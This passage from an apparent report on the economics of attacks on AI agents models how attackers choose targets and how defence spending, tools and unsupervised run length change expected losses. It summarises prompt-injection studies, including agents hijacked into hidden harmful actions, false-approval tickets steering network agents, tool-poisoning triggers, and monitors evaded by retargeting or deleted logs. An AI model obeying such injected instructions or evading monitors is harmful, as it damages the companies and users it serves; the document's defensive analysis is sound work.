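So far we have assumed that the company knows what each agent is worth to the attacker. In *Choosing What to Protect*, Bier, Oliveros and Samuelson (2007) model a defender that doesn't know the attacker's preferences. The defender divides its resources among several locations, and the attacker then chooses where to strike. The paper shows that the defender sometimes does best by leaving a location undefended, and may even prefer to keep a location more vulnerable when making it safer would be free.

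For example, suppose the company has cut the attacker's chance of success against the powerful agent to 1.3 percent. The attacker's expected profit from that agent is then $3,000, so he attacks the small agent instead. The company then adds a free filter that cuts his chance of success against the small agent from 10 to 7 percent. His expected profit there falls to $2,500, so he returns to the powerful agent, and the company's expected loss rises from $5,000 to $13,000.

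*Choosing What to Protect* (Bier, 2007), an article on the same model, calls this a negative externality because protecting one location makes attacks on the others more likely. This externality helps explain why the defender in the model prefers to allocate resources centrally. If two departments each owned one of the agents, the department with the small agent would install the free filter, even though this would make an attack on the other department's agent more likely. Bier and colleagues also find that the defender prefers its allocation to be public, as the company did with its reviewer.

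When the defender doesn't know the attacker's preferences, even a fully rational attacker looks partly random. Say the company thinks its attacker is equally likely to be the thief from the example or a spy who would pay $400,000 for the customer conversations the small agent can read. If the powerful agent has its original defences, the thief would attack it and the spy would attack the small one, so the company has to give each agent a 50 percent chance of being attacked. It could refine that estimate by asking experts what attackers care about. Wang and Bier (2012), in *Optimal Defensive Allocations in the Face of Uncertain Terrorist Preferences*, had experts rank possibilities and inferred from the rankings how much weight terrorists give to each feature of a target.

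How much the defender can achieve also depends on how unequal the targets are. Bier and Gutfraind (2019), in *Risk analysis beyond vulnerability and resilience*, define a system's defensibility as the share of its total value that a given defensive effort would save. In their simple case, protection is perfect and an attack destroys any unprotected target. An attacker who destroys the most valuable unprotected agent would choose the $5.1 million agent in the ten-agent fleet whose other nine agents are worth $100,000 each. Protecting that agent cuts the loss to $100,000, for a defensibility of 83 percent. In a fleet of ten $600,000 agents, protecting one achieves nothing, because the attacker destroys another. If the attacker chose at random and could not see the protection, defensibility would be 8.5 percent for the unequal fleet and 1 percent for the equal one. An attacker who picks the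 most valuable target does more damage to the unequal fleet than a random attacker would on average, but the defender knows which agent to protect first.

### Softer choice rules and the targeting exponent

In the examples above, a difference of a few dollars can send every attacker to a different agent. Real attackers misjudge profits, and they differ in skills and aims. Quantal response is the general name for rules under which people choose better options more often, though not always. The best-known version is the logit rule:

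Share of attacks on an option = exp(its profit ÷ m) ÷ sum of exp(profit ÷ m) over all options

Here exp is the exponential function, and m is an amount of money that sets how loosely choices follow profit. Nearly every attacker chooses the most profitable option when m is close to zero, and all options become about equally popular when m is very large. One justification for the formula is that it gives the exact shares if each attacker adds a personal error or preference to each option's true profit, and these additions are independent and follow a bell-like curve called the Gumbel distribution.

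If m is $5,000 and attackers can also do nothing for zero profit, about 70 percent of them choose the powerful agent, 21 percent choose the small one and 9 percent do nothing. If the company cuts the chance that an attack on the powerful agent succeeds to 1.3 percent, the share of attackers who choose that agent falls to 36 percent. Under the strict rule, it would fall to zero.

The softer rule also changes the advice about the free filter. After that cut, the expected loss per potential attacker is about $6,900. Installing the filter on the small agent sends some attackers back to the powerful one, but it also stops some attacks outright. The expected loss falls to about $6,600, so the company should accept the filter. Bier and colleagues' finding that a defender may refuse free protection is correct in their model, but in this example it depends on attackers reacting sharply to a small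 difference in profit. A company would need good evidence that they do before deliberately leaving an agent weak.

Under the logit rule, each extra $5,000 of profit multiplies an option's share relative to the others by the same factor. If attackers instead think in proportions, and tend to be wrong by a factor of two rather than by $5,000, the logarithm of the expected gain takes the place of profit in the formula. The exponential then becomes a power. Leaving cost aside:

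Share of attacks ∝ (chance of success × gain)^k

The exponent k measures how closely attackers follow expected gain. If all agents are equally easy to breach and the attacker's gain is proportional to the owner's loss B, each agent's share of attacks and its share of compromises are both proportional to B to the power k, and the targeting exponent a equals k.

Otherwise the two exponents differ. With k = 1, the powerful agent attracts four times as many attacks as the small one, because its expected gain before costs is $20,000 against $5,000. But attacks on it succeed a fifth as often, so it accounts for only 44 percent of the compromises. More generally, if gain rises as B to the power g and the chance of success falls as B to the power d, then:

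a = k × (g − d) − d

The second d appears because strong defences reduce compromises twice, by deterring some attackers and by defeating some of those who try anyway. For example, if k and g are both 1 and an agent that can do four times the damage is half as easy to breach, d is 0.5 and the targeting exponent is zero. Compromises then don't rise with damage, even though attackers care a great deal about value.

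The logit and power rules both assume that bad choices are rarer than good ones. *On Bounded Rationality in Cyber-Physical Systems Security* (Sanjab and Saad, 2016) models imperfect attackers differently, using an electricity grid in which false data from hacked sensors can disconnect transmission lines. Its attackers have different levels of ability. Those at the lowest level choose at random, and those at higher levels estimate the cost of losing each line more accurately. If the average level is 1, the paper's distribution puts about 37 percent of attackers at the lowest level. In the paper's simulations, a grid operator who planned for this mixture did better than one who assumed a fully rational attacker, although the advantage shrank as attackers became more capable. *Hybrid defensive resource allocations in the face of partially strategic attackers* (Shan and Zhuang, 2013) also models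 defence against attackers who are not fully strategic.

When only some attackers compare targets, the others will still attack some of a company's least valuable agents, however much more valuable its other agents are.

### What an attacker can see

To apply the payoff rule, an attacker must know at least roughly what each agent would yield, how likely an attempt is to succeed and what resources it would take. Attackers may know only some of this. Bier and Gutfraind mention one attacker who prefers valuable targets but cannot see which ones are protected, and another who can see protection but values all targets equally.

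If the company halves the chance of breaching the powerful agent to 1 percent, the first attacker doesn't notice and still attacks it, so the expected loss is $10,000, as the analyst with a fixed threat predicted. The second attacker would have attacked the small agent from the start because it is easier to breach. Multiplying with a fixed threat therefore works for attackers who cannot see defences, but the two-level model is needed for those who can.

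Defenders can influence what attackers see. *Botnet economics and devising defence schemes from attackers' own reward processes* (Pau, 2013) summarises a model in which attackers pay a cost to switch targets and learn how secure a target is only after they arrive. Well-protected targets do best by advertising their security, and poorly protected ones by hiding their weakness. But if only well-protected companies advertise, attackers can infer that the others are more likely to be poorly protected.

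Outsiders can see only some of an agent's permissions. Vendors publish what their products can connect to and what the default settings allow, so Adversa AI can score agents from public evidence. An agent's behaviour also reveals some of its tools. Anyone who asks the shop's support agent for a refund will find out whether it can issue one. Outsiders are much less likely to know how large a refund it can pay without approval, which databases its credentials give access to, or whether it can start a process with more permissions than its own. Even the owner may not know the agent's effective blast radius.

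Attackers may be able to compare products or companies but not the individual agents behind them. Suppose ten shops use the same support agent and one has connected it to its payment system. If the ten look identical from outside, attackers have no reason to prefer that shop, and the targeting exponent within this group is zero. Disconnecting the payment system would then reduce the damage from a compromise but not its likelihood. If the shop advertises instant refunds of any size, attackers can tell it apart from the other nine, and removing the feature could reduce both the damage and the likelihood.

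An attacker can also investigate before committing much effort, like the one in Brown and Cox's example. If the product is sold publicly, the attacker can buy a copy and practise on it, which reveals a lot about the chance of success but little about what a particular customer has connected to the agent. To learn that, the attacker might send a low-effort first message to many agents and put serious work only into those whose replies suggest access to money. The first messages would reach agents regardless of the damage they could do, while the serious attacks would go mainly to the powerful ones. A company that counted both as attempts could easily conclude that attackers don't care about damage, since the first messages would far outnumber the serious attacks.

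## Why the most powerful agent is not always attacked most

Many attackers send the same attack to every target they can reach without comparing them, so an agent that can transfer millions of dollars receives the same hostile email as one that can only look up opening hours. Others compare targets but pass over the most powerful agent because it is hard to find, hard to break into or better guarded. If these attackers cause most compromises, the likelihood of compromise may barely rise with the damage an agent could do, or may even fall.

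### Attacks in bulk

*The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (Herley, 2010) divides attacks by how their cost grows with the number of targets. Spam is a scalable attack, because doubling the number of targets adds very little to the cost. A non-scalable attack takes work on each target, so doubling the number of targets doubles the cost.

A mass attack reaches far more people than a targeted one for the same money. In one documented campaign, spammers sent 350 million emails and took in about $2,800. If they only broke even, the same money would have paid for an hour of minimum-wage work on each of 386 people. Personalised messages do succeed more often. In an experiment Herley cites, 16 percent of people fell for a generic phishing email and 72 percent for a personalised one. But the spam earned less than a thousandth of a cent per email, so even if personalising the messages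 made them 4.5 times as successful, the spammers could afford to spend only about three thousandths of a cent more on each.

Targeted attackers need victims worth far more than average. They can find them only if value is concentrated in a few targets and they can tell which ones. Wealth meets the first condition, since Herley points out that fewer than 2 percent of Americans are richer than average. A fleet with one $5.1 million operations agent and nine $100,000 support agents also meets it, but outsiders may not be able to tell which agent is which.

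Herley's argument explains why most attacks are made without regard to the target's value, but it also predicts that the remaining attackers will seek out valuable targets. Even a few of these attackers can raise the expected loss substantially. Suppose bulk attackers cause 90 percent of the fleet's 0.2 compromises a year, spread evenly across the agents, and targeted attackers cause the rest, all on the operations agent. That agent then suffers 19 percent of the compromises, and the fleet's expected loss is $210,000, whereas multiplying the averages gives $120,000.

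### Valuable targets that nobody picks

Florêncio and Herley (2011), in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, ask why so many careless internet users come to no harm. Their answer is that a bulk attacker pays to attack everyone but earns only from the people who fall for it. The attack has to pay on average:

(1 − chance that fraud checks stop the theft) × sum of (chance of success × gain) > cost of attacking everyone

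Someone who uses their dog's name as a bank password can be safe because too few other people do the same to make an attack worthwhile. Suppose one person in a hundred chooses such a password, and the attacker's software can find the dog's name for one person in a hundred and the bank username for one in a hundred. The attack then opens one account in a million. If each account holds $100 and a hundred criminals try the attack, they all get into the same accounts and have to share the money, so each earns an average of a millionth of a dollar per person attacked.

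The result is different for an agent that can pay out $5.1 million. Even if the attack worked on only one agent in a million, a lone criminal who could take all the money automatically would earn an average of $5.10 per agent attacked, far more than an email costs. Florêncio and Herley's model covers only consumers and excludes attackers who pursue one particular target.

Large thefts are rarely automatic, though. Herley (2016) explains in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* that banks can reverse most fraudulent transfers, so thieves need "money mules" to receive the money and send it on by a method the bank can't reverse. Each mule can be used for only one or two transfers. Stolen passwords are plentiful, but the shortage of mules limits how many a thief can use.

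When each attack takes individual work, the attacker has to choose targets, and good ones may be hard to recognise. Suppose one shop in 10,000 has connected its support agent to its payment system, and an attacker needs one attempt in 20 to succeed. By Herley's formula, the signs the attacker looks for must be 500 times as common among those shops as among the rest. By Herley's figures, mammograms flag about 94 percent of cancers and 6.5 percent of healthy patients, a ratio of only 14.5. At that ratio, the attacker would have to try nearly 700 shops to find one worth attacking.

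An attacker who used stricter criteria to choose targets would waste less effort but miss more of the good ones. In another of Herley's examples, one target in 100,000 is worth attacking and the attacker needs one attack in ten to succeed. The attacker then attacks fewer than 1 percent of the worthwhile targets.

### Attackers who avoid new work

Attackers also save money by reusing tools. Allodi, Massacci and Williams (2021) report in *The Work-Averse Cyberattacker Model* that attacks on the web use only about 100 of the 50,000 software flaws in public databases. They explain that writing a reliable exploit, the code that takes advantage of a flaw, costs a lot up front, while reusing an old one costs almost nothing. In their model, mass attackers keep using an exploit until so many victims have patched the flaw that building another is worthwhile. They wait longer when the new exploit is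 expensive, and switch sooner when it would open up many new machines or when each machine earns them more.

The model predicts that mass attackers will prefer simple flaws, replace exploits slowly and rarely exploit a second flaw in the same version of a program. Allodi and colleagues tested this on records from the security company Symantec, covering more than a million computers for up to three years each. In every category of software, the most common pattern was a repeat attack through the same flaw. A computer became more likely to face an attack on a new flaw than on the old one only after about 800 days. The results for server software were mixed. Allodi and Massacci (2015) had already found in *The Work-Averse Attacker Model* that one flaw accounts for the great majority of attacks on each software version.

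Allodi and colleagues also cite evidence that the standard severity score for a flaw poorly predicts whether anyone attacks it. Similarly, an attacker whose hostile instructions work on a popular support agent may keep sending them for months and never study the more powerful agent that one company built for itself.

This evidence has limits. Allodi and colleagues describe mass attackers, and expect even them to prefer high-impact flaws when several are equally easy to exploit. The researchers collected their data in 2013, and a hostile instruction in plain English may take much less work to write than the exploits of that time did.

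Some attackers who get into a system stop before doing as much damage as they could. Allodi and Etalle (2017), in *Towards Realistic Threat Modeling*, model a two-stage attack on an industrial plant worth 1,000 to the attacker. The first stage costs 100 and always succeeds. The second costs another 200, succeeds four times in five and loses value the longer it takes. If the first stage yields half the total value, the second adds an expected 400 at most, so it is worth doing only if the attacker can finish quickly. If the first stage yields three quarters or more, the second is never worth doing.

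An attacker who has stolen a customer list through a coding agent might not bother to use the company's release pipeline to reach its production systems. Access to the pipeline increases the agent's effective blast radius, but may do little to attract this attacker.

### The price of deterrence

A company can make its powerful agents less attractive to attackers by defending them better. If it defends them well enough, the agents that could do the most damage become the least likely to be compromised.

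Gordon and Loeb's 2002 model, a standard way to decide how much to spend on security, assumes that the threat is fixed. Each extra dollar lowers the chance of a breach by less than the one before, and for the two types of curve they studied, the best amount to spend is never more than about 37 percent of the expected loss. Ebel and Mitra (2022), in *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity*, add an attacker who decides how many times to try. If each attempt succeeds with probability s and costs c, and a breach earns G, the attacker chooses the number of attempts y that maximises:

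G × (1 − (1 − s)^y) − c × y

An attacker does best by making no attempts when s is at most 1 − exp(−c/G). Ebel and Mitra use the term "price of deterrence" for the spending needed to lower s to that level.

In one of their examples, scaled here so that one unit is $10,000, a breach costs the company $100,000 and earns the attacker the same amount. An attempt costs $10,000 and succeeds 75 percent of the time if the company adds no defence. Spending $10,000 halves that chance, and spending $20,000 cuts it to a third of its original level. Their formulas give these results (attempts can be fractional in the model):

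| Spending on defence | Success per attempt | Attempts | Chance of a breach | Spending plus expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 75% | 1.9 | 93% | $92,800 |
| $21,500 | 24% | 3.7 | 63% | $84,700 |
| $68,800 | 9.5% | 0 | 0% | $68,800 |

Deterrence costs $68,800. This is the company's cheapest option, although it is well above Gordon and Loeb's ceiling. A company that spent only $21,500 would see attempts almost double and might wrongly conclude that its defences had failed.

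Ebel and Mitra also use a second curve. With the same 75 percent starting point, each further $10,000 of defence multiplies the success chance by 0.75. Deterrence then becomes cheaper relative to the loss as the agent becomes more powerful:

| Loss and gain from a breach | Price of deterrence | Expected loss with no added defence | Cheapest choice | Resulting chance of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
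| $50,000 | $49,400 | $42,800 | Spend nothing | 86% |
| $100,000 | $71,800 | $92,800 | Deter | 0% |
| $1,000,000 | $150,300 | $992,800 | Deter | 0% |

A company that made the cheapest choice each time would leave its $50,000 agent exposed and keep attackers away from its $1 million agent. The likelihood of compromise would then fall as the potential damage rose, even though the attackers cared only about money.

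This reversal depends on the shape of the curve. On the first curve, deterring attacks on the $1 million agent would cost about $744,000, so the cost of deterrence rises roughly in step with the attacker's prize. The reversal also depends on how often an undefended attempt succeeds. For the $100,000 agent on the second curve, the cheapest choice switches from full deterrence to no spending at all once that rate exceeds about 80 percent. Companies may also spend less than is optimal in the model, and Adversa AI's scores suggest that more powerful agents are less well defended.

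### Where deterred attackers go

Attackers who give up on one agent may try another. This shift to a different target or method is called displacement. Florêncio and Herley mention an attack that tricks European card terminals into accepting a wrong PIN. They thought thieves didn't need it, because European shops also accepted American cards that lacked that protection.

Displacement can make a single agent much cheaper to protect. Suppose the attacker in Ebel and Mitra's first example has time for only one target and could make a $20,000 profit elsewhere. The company then needs to spend only about $27,000 to make the other target more attractive, compared with $68,800 to make the attacker give up altogether. But if the other target belongs to the same company, spending the $27,000 only moves the loss to another part of its fleet.

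An attacker can also shift effort between kinds of harm within one agent. According to Nagaraj and Lee's detection-deflection theorem, better detection pushes an attacker with a fixed amount of effort towards irreversible harm. Monitoring works best on harm that builds up over time. In one of their examples, a compromised trading agent takes 20 seconds to drift past its borrowing limit, and monitors that check it ten times a second detect the drift after about 3.5 seconds. An irreversible act takes no time in their model, so the monitors cannot interrupt it.

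Monitors can also miss attacks. Nagaraj and Lee describe a coding agent whose monitors all count destructive operations but never check what those operations affect. An attacker could switch targets from a scratch copy of the code to the main copy without changing the count, and more monitors of the same kind wouldn't help.

A numerical example shows how much depends on the fixed effort. Suppose attackers spend 100 hours a year on an agent, 80 of them on refund fraud that would cost $50,000 and 20 on irreversible transfers that would cost $500,000. Each hour has a 0.02 percent chance of success. The expected loss is $800 from refunds and $2,000 from transfers, or $2,800 in all. The company then installs a monitor that stops all refund fraud:

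- If all 80 hours move to transfers, the expected loss rises to $10,000. Compromise likelihood stays at 2 percent, but the average damage per compromise rises from $140,000 to $500,000.
- If the attackers give up on those 80 hours, the expected loss falls to $2,000.

The monitor reduces the expected loss only if less than a tenth of the 80 hours moves to transfers.

*On the Economics of Ransomware* (Laszka, Farhang and Grossklags, 2017) models attackers who can divide their effort between two groups of organisations, such as hospitals and universities, but who attack only if the ransoms would cover their costs. Victims pay only if the ransom is no more than the cost of losing their data, and better backups reduce that cost.

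For example, if the ransomware costs $200,000 to develop and another $200,000 to spread, and 50 victims would pay $10,000 each, the attackers would make a $100,000 profit. If better backups halve what victims will pay, the income falls to $250,000 and the attack is not worth starting, so limiting the damage also reduces the likelihood of an attack. But attackers who have already developed the ransomware would still go ahead, because spending another $200,000 would bring in $250,000.

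The fixed-effort assumption therefore suits attackers who already have their tools, or state employees who will be paid to attack something anyway. Over a longer period, criminals who can't make a profit are more likely to leave. A company that installs a new monitor should plan for displacement first, and count on attackers leaving only if it has evidence that they do.

### When language models do the tailoring

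These arguments all assume that attacks cost something. Herley notes that the profit constraint disappears if the cost is zero. In the work-averse model, attackers have no reason to delay a new exploit if it costs nothing to build. Carlini and co-authors argued in 2025 that language models make it profitable to tailor attacks to many small victims.

If a model could write a tailored message for one cent, $2,800 would pay for 280,000 of them instead of 386 hours of human work. But to match the original spam's return, each message would have to earn about 1,250 times as much as one spam email. Even if tailoring made messages 4.5 times as successful, each victim would have to be worth nearly 280 times as much. As tailoring became cheaper, attackers would therefore find it worthwhile to target moderately valuable agents long before the least valuable ones.

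As attacks become cheaper, they reach smaller victims, which weakens the link between damage and likelihood. Suppose an attempt on any agent in the ten-agent fleet succeeds 2 percent of the time, and the attacker gains whatever the company loses. The attacker's expected gain is $102,000 from an attempt on the operations agent and $2,000 from an attempt on a support agent. If an attempt costs $5,000, only the operations agent is worth attacking. With one attempt a year, the company's expected loss is $102,000, which is 8.5 times the $12,000 that multiplying the averages would give. If the cost falls to $100, it pays to attack all ten agents once a year, and the company's expected loss rises to $120,000. Multiplying the averages now gives the right answer, because every agent is equally likely to be compromised.

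Easier scouting has the opposite effect. Attackers who used to send everyone the same email could use a model to question each shop's agent, then concentrate on the agents that can issue large refunds. An agent's chance of being attacked would then rise with the damage it could do, which it didn't before. A shortage of money mules would strengthen the link further, because criminals who could break into thousands of agents but cash out from only a few would choose the most profitable.

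Whether the link strengthens or weakens overall depends on whether scouting targets or tailoring attacks becomes easier more quickly. Scouting AI agents could become easy very quickly, since it may take no more than a conversation. Easier tailoring would then bring more attacks on less powerful agents without making powerful ones any safer.

Deterrence also costs more when attempts are cheaper. If an attempt on Ebel and Mitra's $100,000 agent cost $1,000 instead of $10,000, deterrence would cost about $744,000 on the first curve and $150,000 on the second, both more than the agent could lose. On the second curve, deterring attacks on a $1 million agent would cost about $230,000, which would still be worthwhile. The company might then deter attacks only on its most powerful agents.

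A defender could also remove dangerous abilities from its agents. Nagaraj and Lee model an arms race in which attackers and defenders both use AI. The defender has to keep improving its detection as attackers become more capable, but if it deletes an ability from an agent, no future attacker can use that ability, however capable.

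## How tools and attacks raise likelihood and damage together

Removing an ability from an agent limits the damage an attacker can do through the agent, and often closes a way into it. If a shop disconnects its support agent from the inbox, attackers can no longer email instructions to the agent or use it to send mail. For the same reason, adding a tool can raise likelihood and damage together, even if attackers don't care how much an agent can do. Long unsupervised runs, connections that let one agent steer another, and attacks that disable recovery have a similar effect.

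### Tools that are also ways in

An agent reads whatever its tools return, so any tool that fetches outside text gives attackers another place to leave instructions. *SoK* (2026), a survey of the attack surface of AI agents, also lists weaknesses in the tools themselves. An attacker who steers the model can insert extra commands into a shell, make a file tool access files outside its permitted folder, or make a browser tool send requests to a company's internal servers. These attacks require only that the agent has the tool and that the model chooses its inputs, which is how agents normally work.

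Suppose each connector adds about one percentage point to an agent's yearly chance of compromise and $50,000 to the damage it could do. An agent with one connector has an expected loss of $500 a year. With ten connectors, the chance is about 10 percent and the damage $500,000, so the expected loss is about $50,000. The loss grows a hundredfold because a malicious instruction that arrives through any one connector can make the agent use all ten. If the company split the work among ten agents with one connector each, and none could instruct another, the total expected loss would be $5,000 a year.

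Not every tool adds to both factors. A refund tool lets an attacker take money but brings in little outside text, while web search brings in a great deal of outside text and may add little damage. Extra tools can even make an attack less likely to succeed. *SEAL* (2026) tests a tool-poisoning attack that relies on an optimised trigger phrase. A trigger optimised for an agent with three tools failed completely when the agent had twenty. When the optimisation included larger sets of tools, the attack worked two thirds of the time with twenty. The test used one small model, so the result shows only that likelihood need not rise with every added tool.

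### AIRQ's scores for 100 agents

In June 2026, Adversa AI published AIRQ scores for 100 production agents in ten classes. Coding agents and computer agents, which operate a whole desktop, were the two classes with the widest attack surfaces, the largest blast radii and the thinnest defences. Tool execution alone explained 76 percent of the variance in blast radius. The lethal trifecta appeared in 98 of the 100 agents, so it can hardly explain why some scored worse than others.

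AIRQ counts an attack surface of 5 or more as wide and a defence score of 7 or more, out of 15, as adequate. Of the 51 agents with wide attack surfaces, 11 (22 percent) had adequate defences, compared with 33 of the other 49 (67 percent). Adversa AI connects this gap to employees often installing coding and computer agents themselves, so that the agents miss the login, network and data-loss controls that come with centrally purchased software. In Ebel and Mitra's second example, a company did best by defending its most powerful agents most heavily, but AIRQ's scores suggest that the market has done the opposite.

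It is unclear how far that pattern can be trusted. Adversa AI, a security vendor, calls the project vendor-neutral and lists contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike and NIST, but the project's three leaders all have ties to the company. The scores are judgements rather than compromise rates. Defence scores also depend on what vendors disclose, and Adversa AI found no public evidence for 83 percent of the defences it credited.

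The scoring rules could also produce much of the correlation. The attack-surface factor for tool execution covers shell access, files and credentials. Blast radius has separate factors for code execution, files and credentials, which together make up half its weight. Suppose an agent with none of these gains a shell and the user's files and keys, and scores 3 out of 4 on each factor. That one change adds 0.9 points to its attack-surface score and 3.75 to its blast-radius score, before any minimum score applies.

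Adversa AI says this is not double counting, because the two scores measure different aspects of a capability. That distinction is fair, but an agent with no shell still scores low on both, so the scores will tend to move together across agents. If the 76 percent refers to this same tool-execution factor, part of it results from how the scores are calculated.

Attention from researchers could have a similar effect. AIRQ raises an attack-surface factor by up to two points when someone has published a flaw in the agent being scored. Popular, powerful agents probably get more scrutiny, and Adversa AI itself warns that a long record of vulnerabilities often means an agent is "more examined".

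Some classes don't fit this pattern. Business-process agents, which handle jobs such as customer support from start to finish, have an above-average blast radius but relatively narrow exposure and the second-best defences of the ten classes. Data-engineering agents are a weaker counterexample. They have the smallest attack surface of any class, because they mostly work on sources their operators chose, and they often hold direct credentials to a company's data warehouse, but Adversa AI doesn't list them among the high-blast classes. An agent can therefore hold a lot of power without being unusually exposed, although few of the agents in AIRQ do.

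### How often attacks succeed in tests

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin et al., 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 models. To win, an attacker usually had to make the agent take a harmful action without mentioning it to the user. Computer-use and coding agents, the two classes that AIRQ rates as most exposed, were harder to breach than agents using ordinary tools. Attacks succeeded in 3.13 percent of attempts on computer-use agents and 2.51 percent on coding agents, compared with 4.82 percent on agents using ordinary tools. Success rates varied more between models than between classes, ranging from 0.5 to 8.5 percent.

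These results are compatible with AIRQ, because the competition always gave the agent the hostile text. They measure how often an attack works once it arrives, while AIRQ's attack surface also reflects how many places it could arrive from. If a coding agent reads five hostile inputs and each has an independent 2.51 percent chance of success, at least one succeeds 11.9 percent of the time. An agent that reads only one hostile input, with a 4.82 percent chance of success, is less likely to be compromised, even though it resists each input less well. Neither source measures how many hostile inputs an agent of each class encounters in practice.

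In Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6, which VentureBeat reported in February 2026, attack success rates differed widely between AIRQ's two riskiest classes. All 200 attempts failed in a constrained coding environment. When the system worked through a graphical interface and had no safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 percent of the time.

Better models can also weaken the link between likelihood and damage. According to The Decoder, Claude Opus 5 resisted all the attacks in 129 browser scenarios, and the success rate after 15 attempts on a general test by the security firm Gray Swan fell to 2.0 percent, from 5.5 percent for Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that the company's most capable model at the time was also its most robust on an external prompt-injection benchmark. Across the models in the competition, Dziemian and colleagues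 found only a weak correlation (−0.31) between capability and attack success. More capable models were if anything slightly harder to hijack, but with only 13 models this could easily be chance.

A company can lose this benefit by giving the more robust model more access. If the chance that an attack succeeds falls by half and the company then gives the agent access to twice as many outside sources and twice as much money, the likelihood of compromise returns to its original level and the expected loss is twice what it was at the start.

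An agent can also keep a powerful tool without letting outside text control it. *NetInjectBench* (Shayoni, Shoaib and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that read tickets and logs about a computer network and could also change its configuration. Some of these contained false claims, for example that a manager had already approved a change. With no defence, the agents took an unsafe action in 82.5 percent of 240 attacks. Removing the configuration tool cut this rate to 5 percent but also blocked every legitimate change. A check that looked up each proposed change in a separate approval system stopped all 240 attacks and let every approved change through.

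The researchers used three small models, let each agent take only one action, and assumed that attackers could not alter the approval records. Under those conditions, the tool could still do just as much damage, but an attacker could no longer gain use of it by having the agent read a hostile ticket.

### Longer unsupervised runs

Giving an agent more independence usually means letting it take more steps before anyone checks its work. Lazer, Aryal and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity*, rank AI systems on five levels of autonomy, with security risk rising from minimal at the lowest level to very high at the highest. Their ranking is qualitative, but Nagaraj and Lee give a formula for the likelihood. If each step has the same chance h of a harmful action, called the hazard, and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one harmful action in T steps is:

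P = 1 − (1 − h)^T

Under Nagaraj and Lee's formula, with h at 0.01, the probability P that a run goes wrong is 11.4 percent for 12 steps and 21.4 percent for 24. Doubling the steps multiplies P by 2 − P, which is always less than 2, because some runs that go wrong in the second half had already gone wrong in the first. This contradicts their claim that doubling the number of steps raises P "super-linearly" when h is small.

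Expected loss can grow faster than the number of steps, though, because a longer run also gives an attacker more time. Suppose the harmful action is a compromise, and an attacker who has taken control does $1,000 of damage at that step and at every later one until a person reviews the run:

| Steps before review | Chance of compromise | Average damage per compromise | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
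| 12 | 11.4% | $6,620 | $752 |
| 24 | 21.4% | $12,981 | $2,782 |

Doubling the run multiplies the expected loss by 3.7. A company with one agent of each kind would have a total expected loss of $3,534, about 10 percent more than twice the product of the average likelihood and the average damage. The two agents can have the same model and permissions, and the attackers needn't prefer either.

Reviewing the 24-step run halfway through does not change the 21.4 percent chance of at least one compromise. But if the review always removes the attacker, it reduces the expected loss from $2,782 to $1,504, a benefit that a count of compromises would not show.

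In real agents, the chance of compromise is unlikely to be the same at every step. In *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents*, Rashidi (2026) planted hostile instructions at different points in 20 tasks that each normally took three tool calls. An agent built on GPT-4o-mini, an old model, followed the instruction in 12 tasks when it came with the first tool's output, in 4 when it came with the second's and in 2 when it came with the third's. Most of the later instructions failed because the agent finished before reaching them. An agent built on Claude Haiku followed none of the instructions.

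Rashidi's results conflict on whether shorter runs are safer. The abstract reports that capping the number of turns made no difference, but the paper's summary of the experiments reports that attack success fell from 65 to 10 percent when the agent was limited to three turns. The experiments used only twenty tasks, which is too few to settle the question.

The Claude Opus 4.6 test results depart from the formula in a similar way, although they count attempts instead of steps. If each attempt on the graphical system independently had a 17.8 percent chance of success, the chance of at least one success would pass 78 percent by the eighth attempt. In the tests, it reached 78.6 percent only by the two-hundredth. One likely explanation is that some situations are easy to exploit and others resist nearly every attack, so repeated attempts succeed mostly in situations where an early attempt would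 have succeeded too. If so, an assessor who puts an average hazard into the formula will overestimate how quickly the likelihood rises.

### Attacks that also defeat recovery

The formula treats a harmful action the same whether the agent made a mistake or an attacker caused it, but an attacker can also interfere with the people trying to limit the damage. Nagaraj and Lee define the recoverable share of a loss as the chance of detecting the harm in time multiplied by the chance of then repairing it. If each chance is 92 percent, the company recovers about 85 percent of its losses on average. An attacker who deletes logs and quickly transfers money elsewhere might cut both chances to 50 percent, which would reduce the average recovery to 25 percent.

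The same attack makes harmful actions more frequent and may widen the agent's reach by activating permissions it rarely uses. This is the wrong-way risk described earlier, and Nagaraj and Lee's parameters for a customer-service agent allow a rough sketch of its size. With attacks on 3 percent of sessions, 12 steps in each session, and a hazard per step that rises from 0.004 to 0.18 during an attack, the factors are:

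| | No attack | Attack | Average over all sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a harmful action | 4.7% | 90.8% | 7.3% |
| Unrecovered share | 15% | 75% | 16.8% |
| Reach | 1 | 2.5 | 1.045 |
| Product of the three | 0.0070 | 1.70 | 0.0128 |

The bottom right figure comes from multiplying the three averages. The true average weights the product for each kind of session by its share of sessions: 0.97 × 0.0070 + 0.03 × 1.70 = 0.058, about 4.5 times the bottom right figure. Attacked sessions make up 3 percent of sessions but account for 88 percent of the expected loss. An assessor can avoid the error by estimating the three quantities separately for attacked and ordinary sessions, multiplying within each group, and then taking the weighted average.

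Separating the groups also changes which defence looks best. Halving the number of attacks would reduce the expected loss by 44 percent. Keeping the agent's reach at its normal level during an attack would reduce it by 53 percent, and keeping recovery at its normal level would reduce it by 71 percent. A company that tested its backups and fraud checks only on accidental errors wouldn't know whether they would work as well during an attack.

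Nagaraj and Lee's full simulation gave a smaller ratio, 2.12 ($1,775 against $838). Unlike the sketch, it includes irreversible transfers with a median size of $80,000, among other details. Nobody can recover those transfers even in an ordinary session, so an attack cannot make their recovery worse, which may partly explain the lower ratio. Both ratios depend on illustrative parameters.

In the simulation, more human review before actions reduced the chance of a large irreversible transfer, but spending more on recovery did not change that chance. The 71 percent saving therefore applies only to losses that a company could in principle recover.

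Attacked sessions also made up 98 percent of the costliest 1 percent of sessions, so about a third of attacked sessions were in that group, compared with roughly one in 5,000 ordinary sessions. Because ordinary sessions far outnumber attacked ones, a company that estimated its losses from everyday errors could have plenty of data and still miss nearly all the worst cases.

### Effective blast radius and stepping stones

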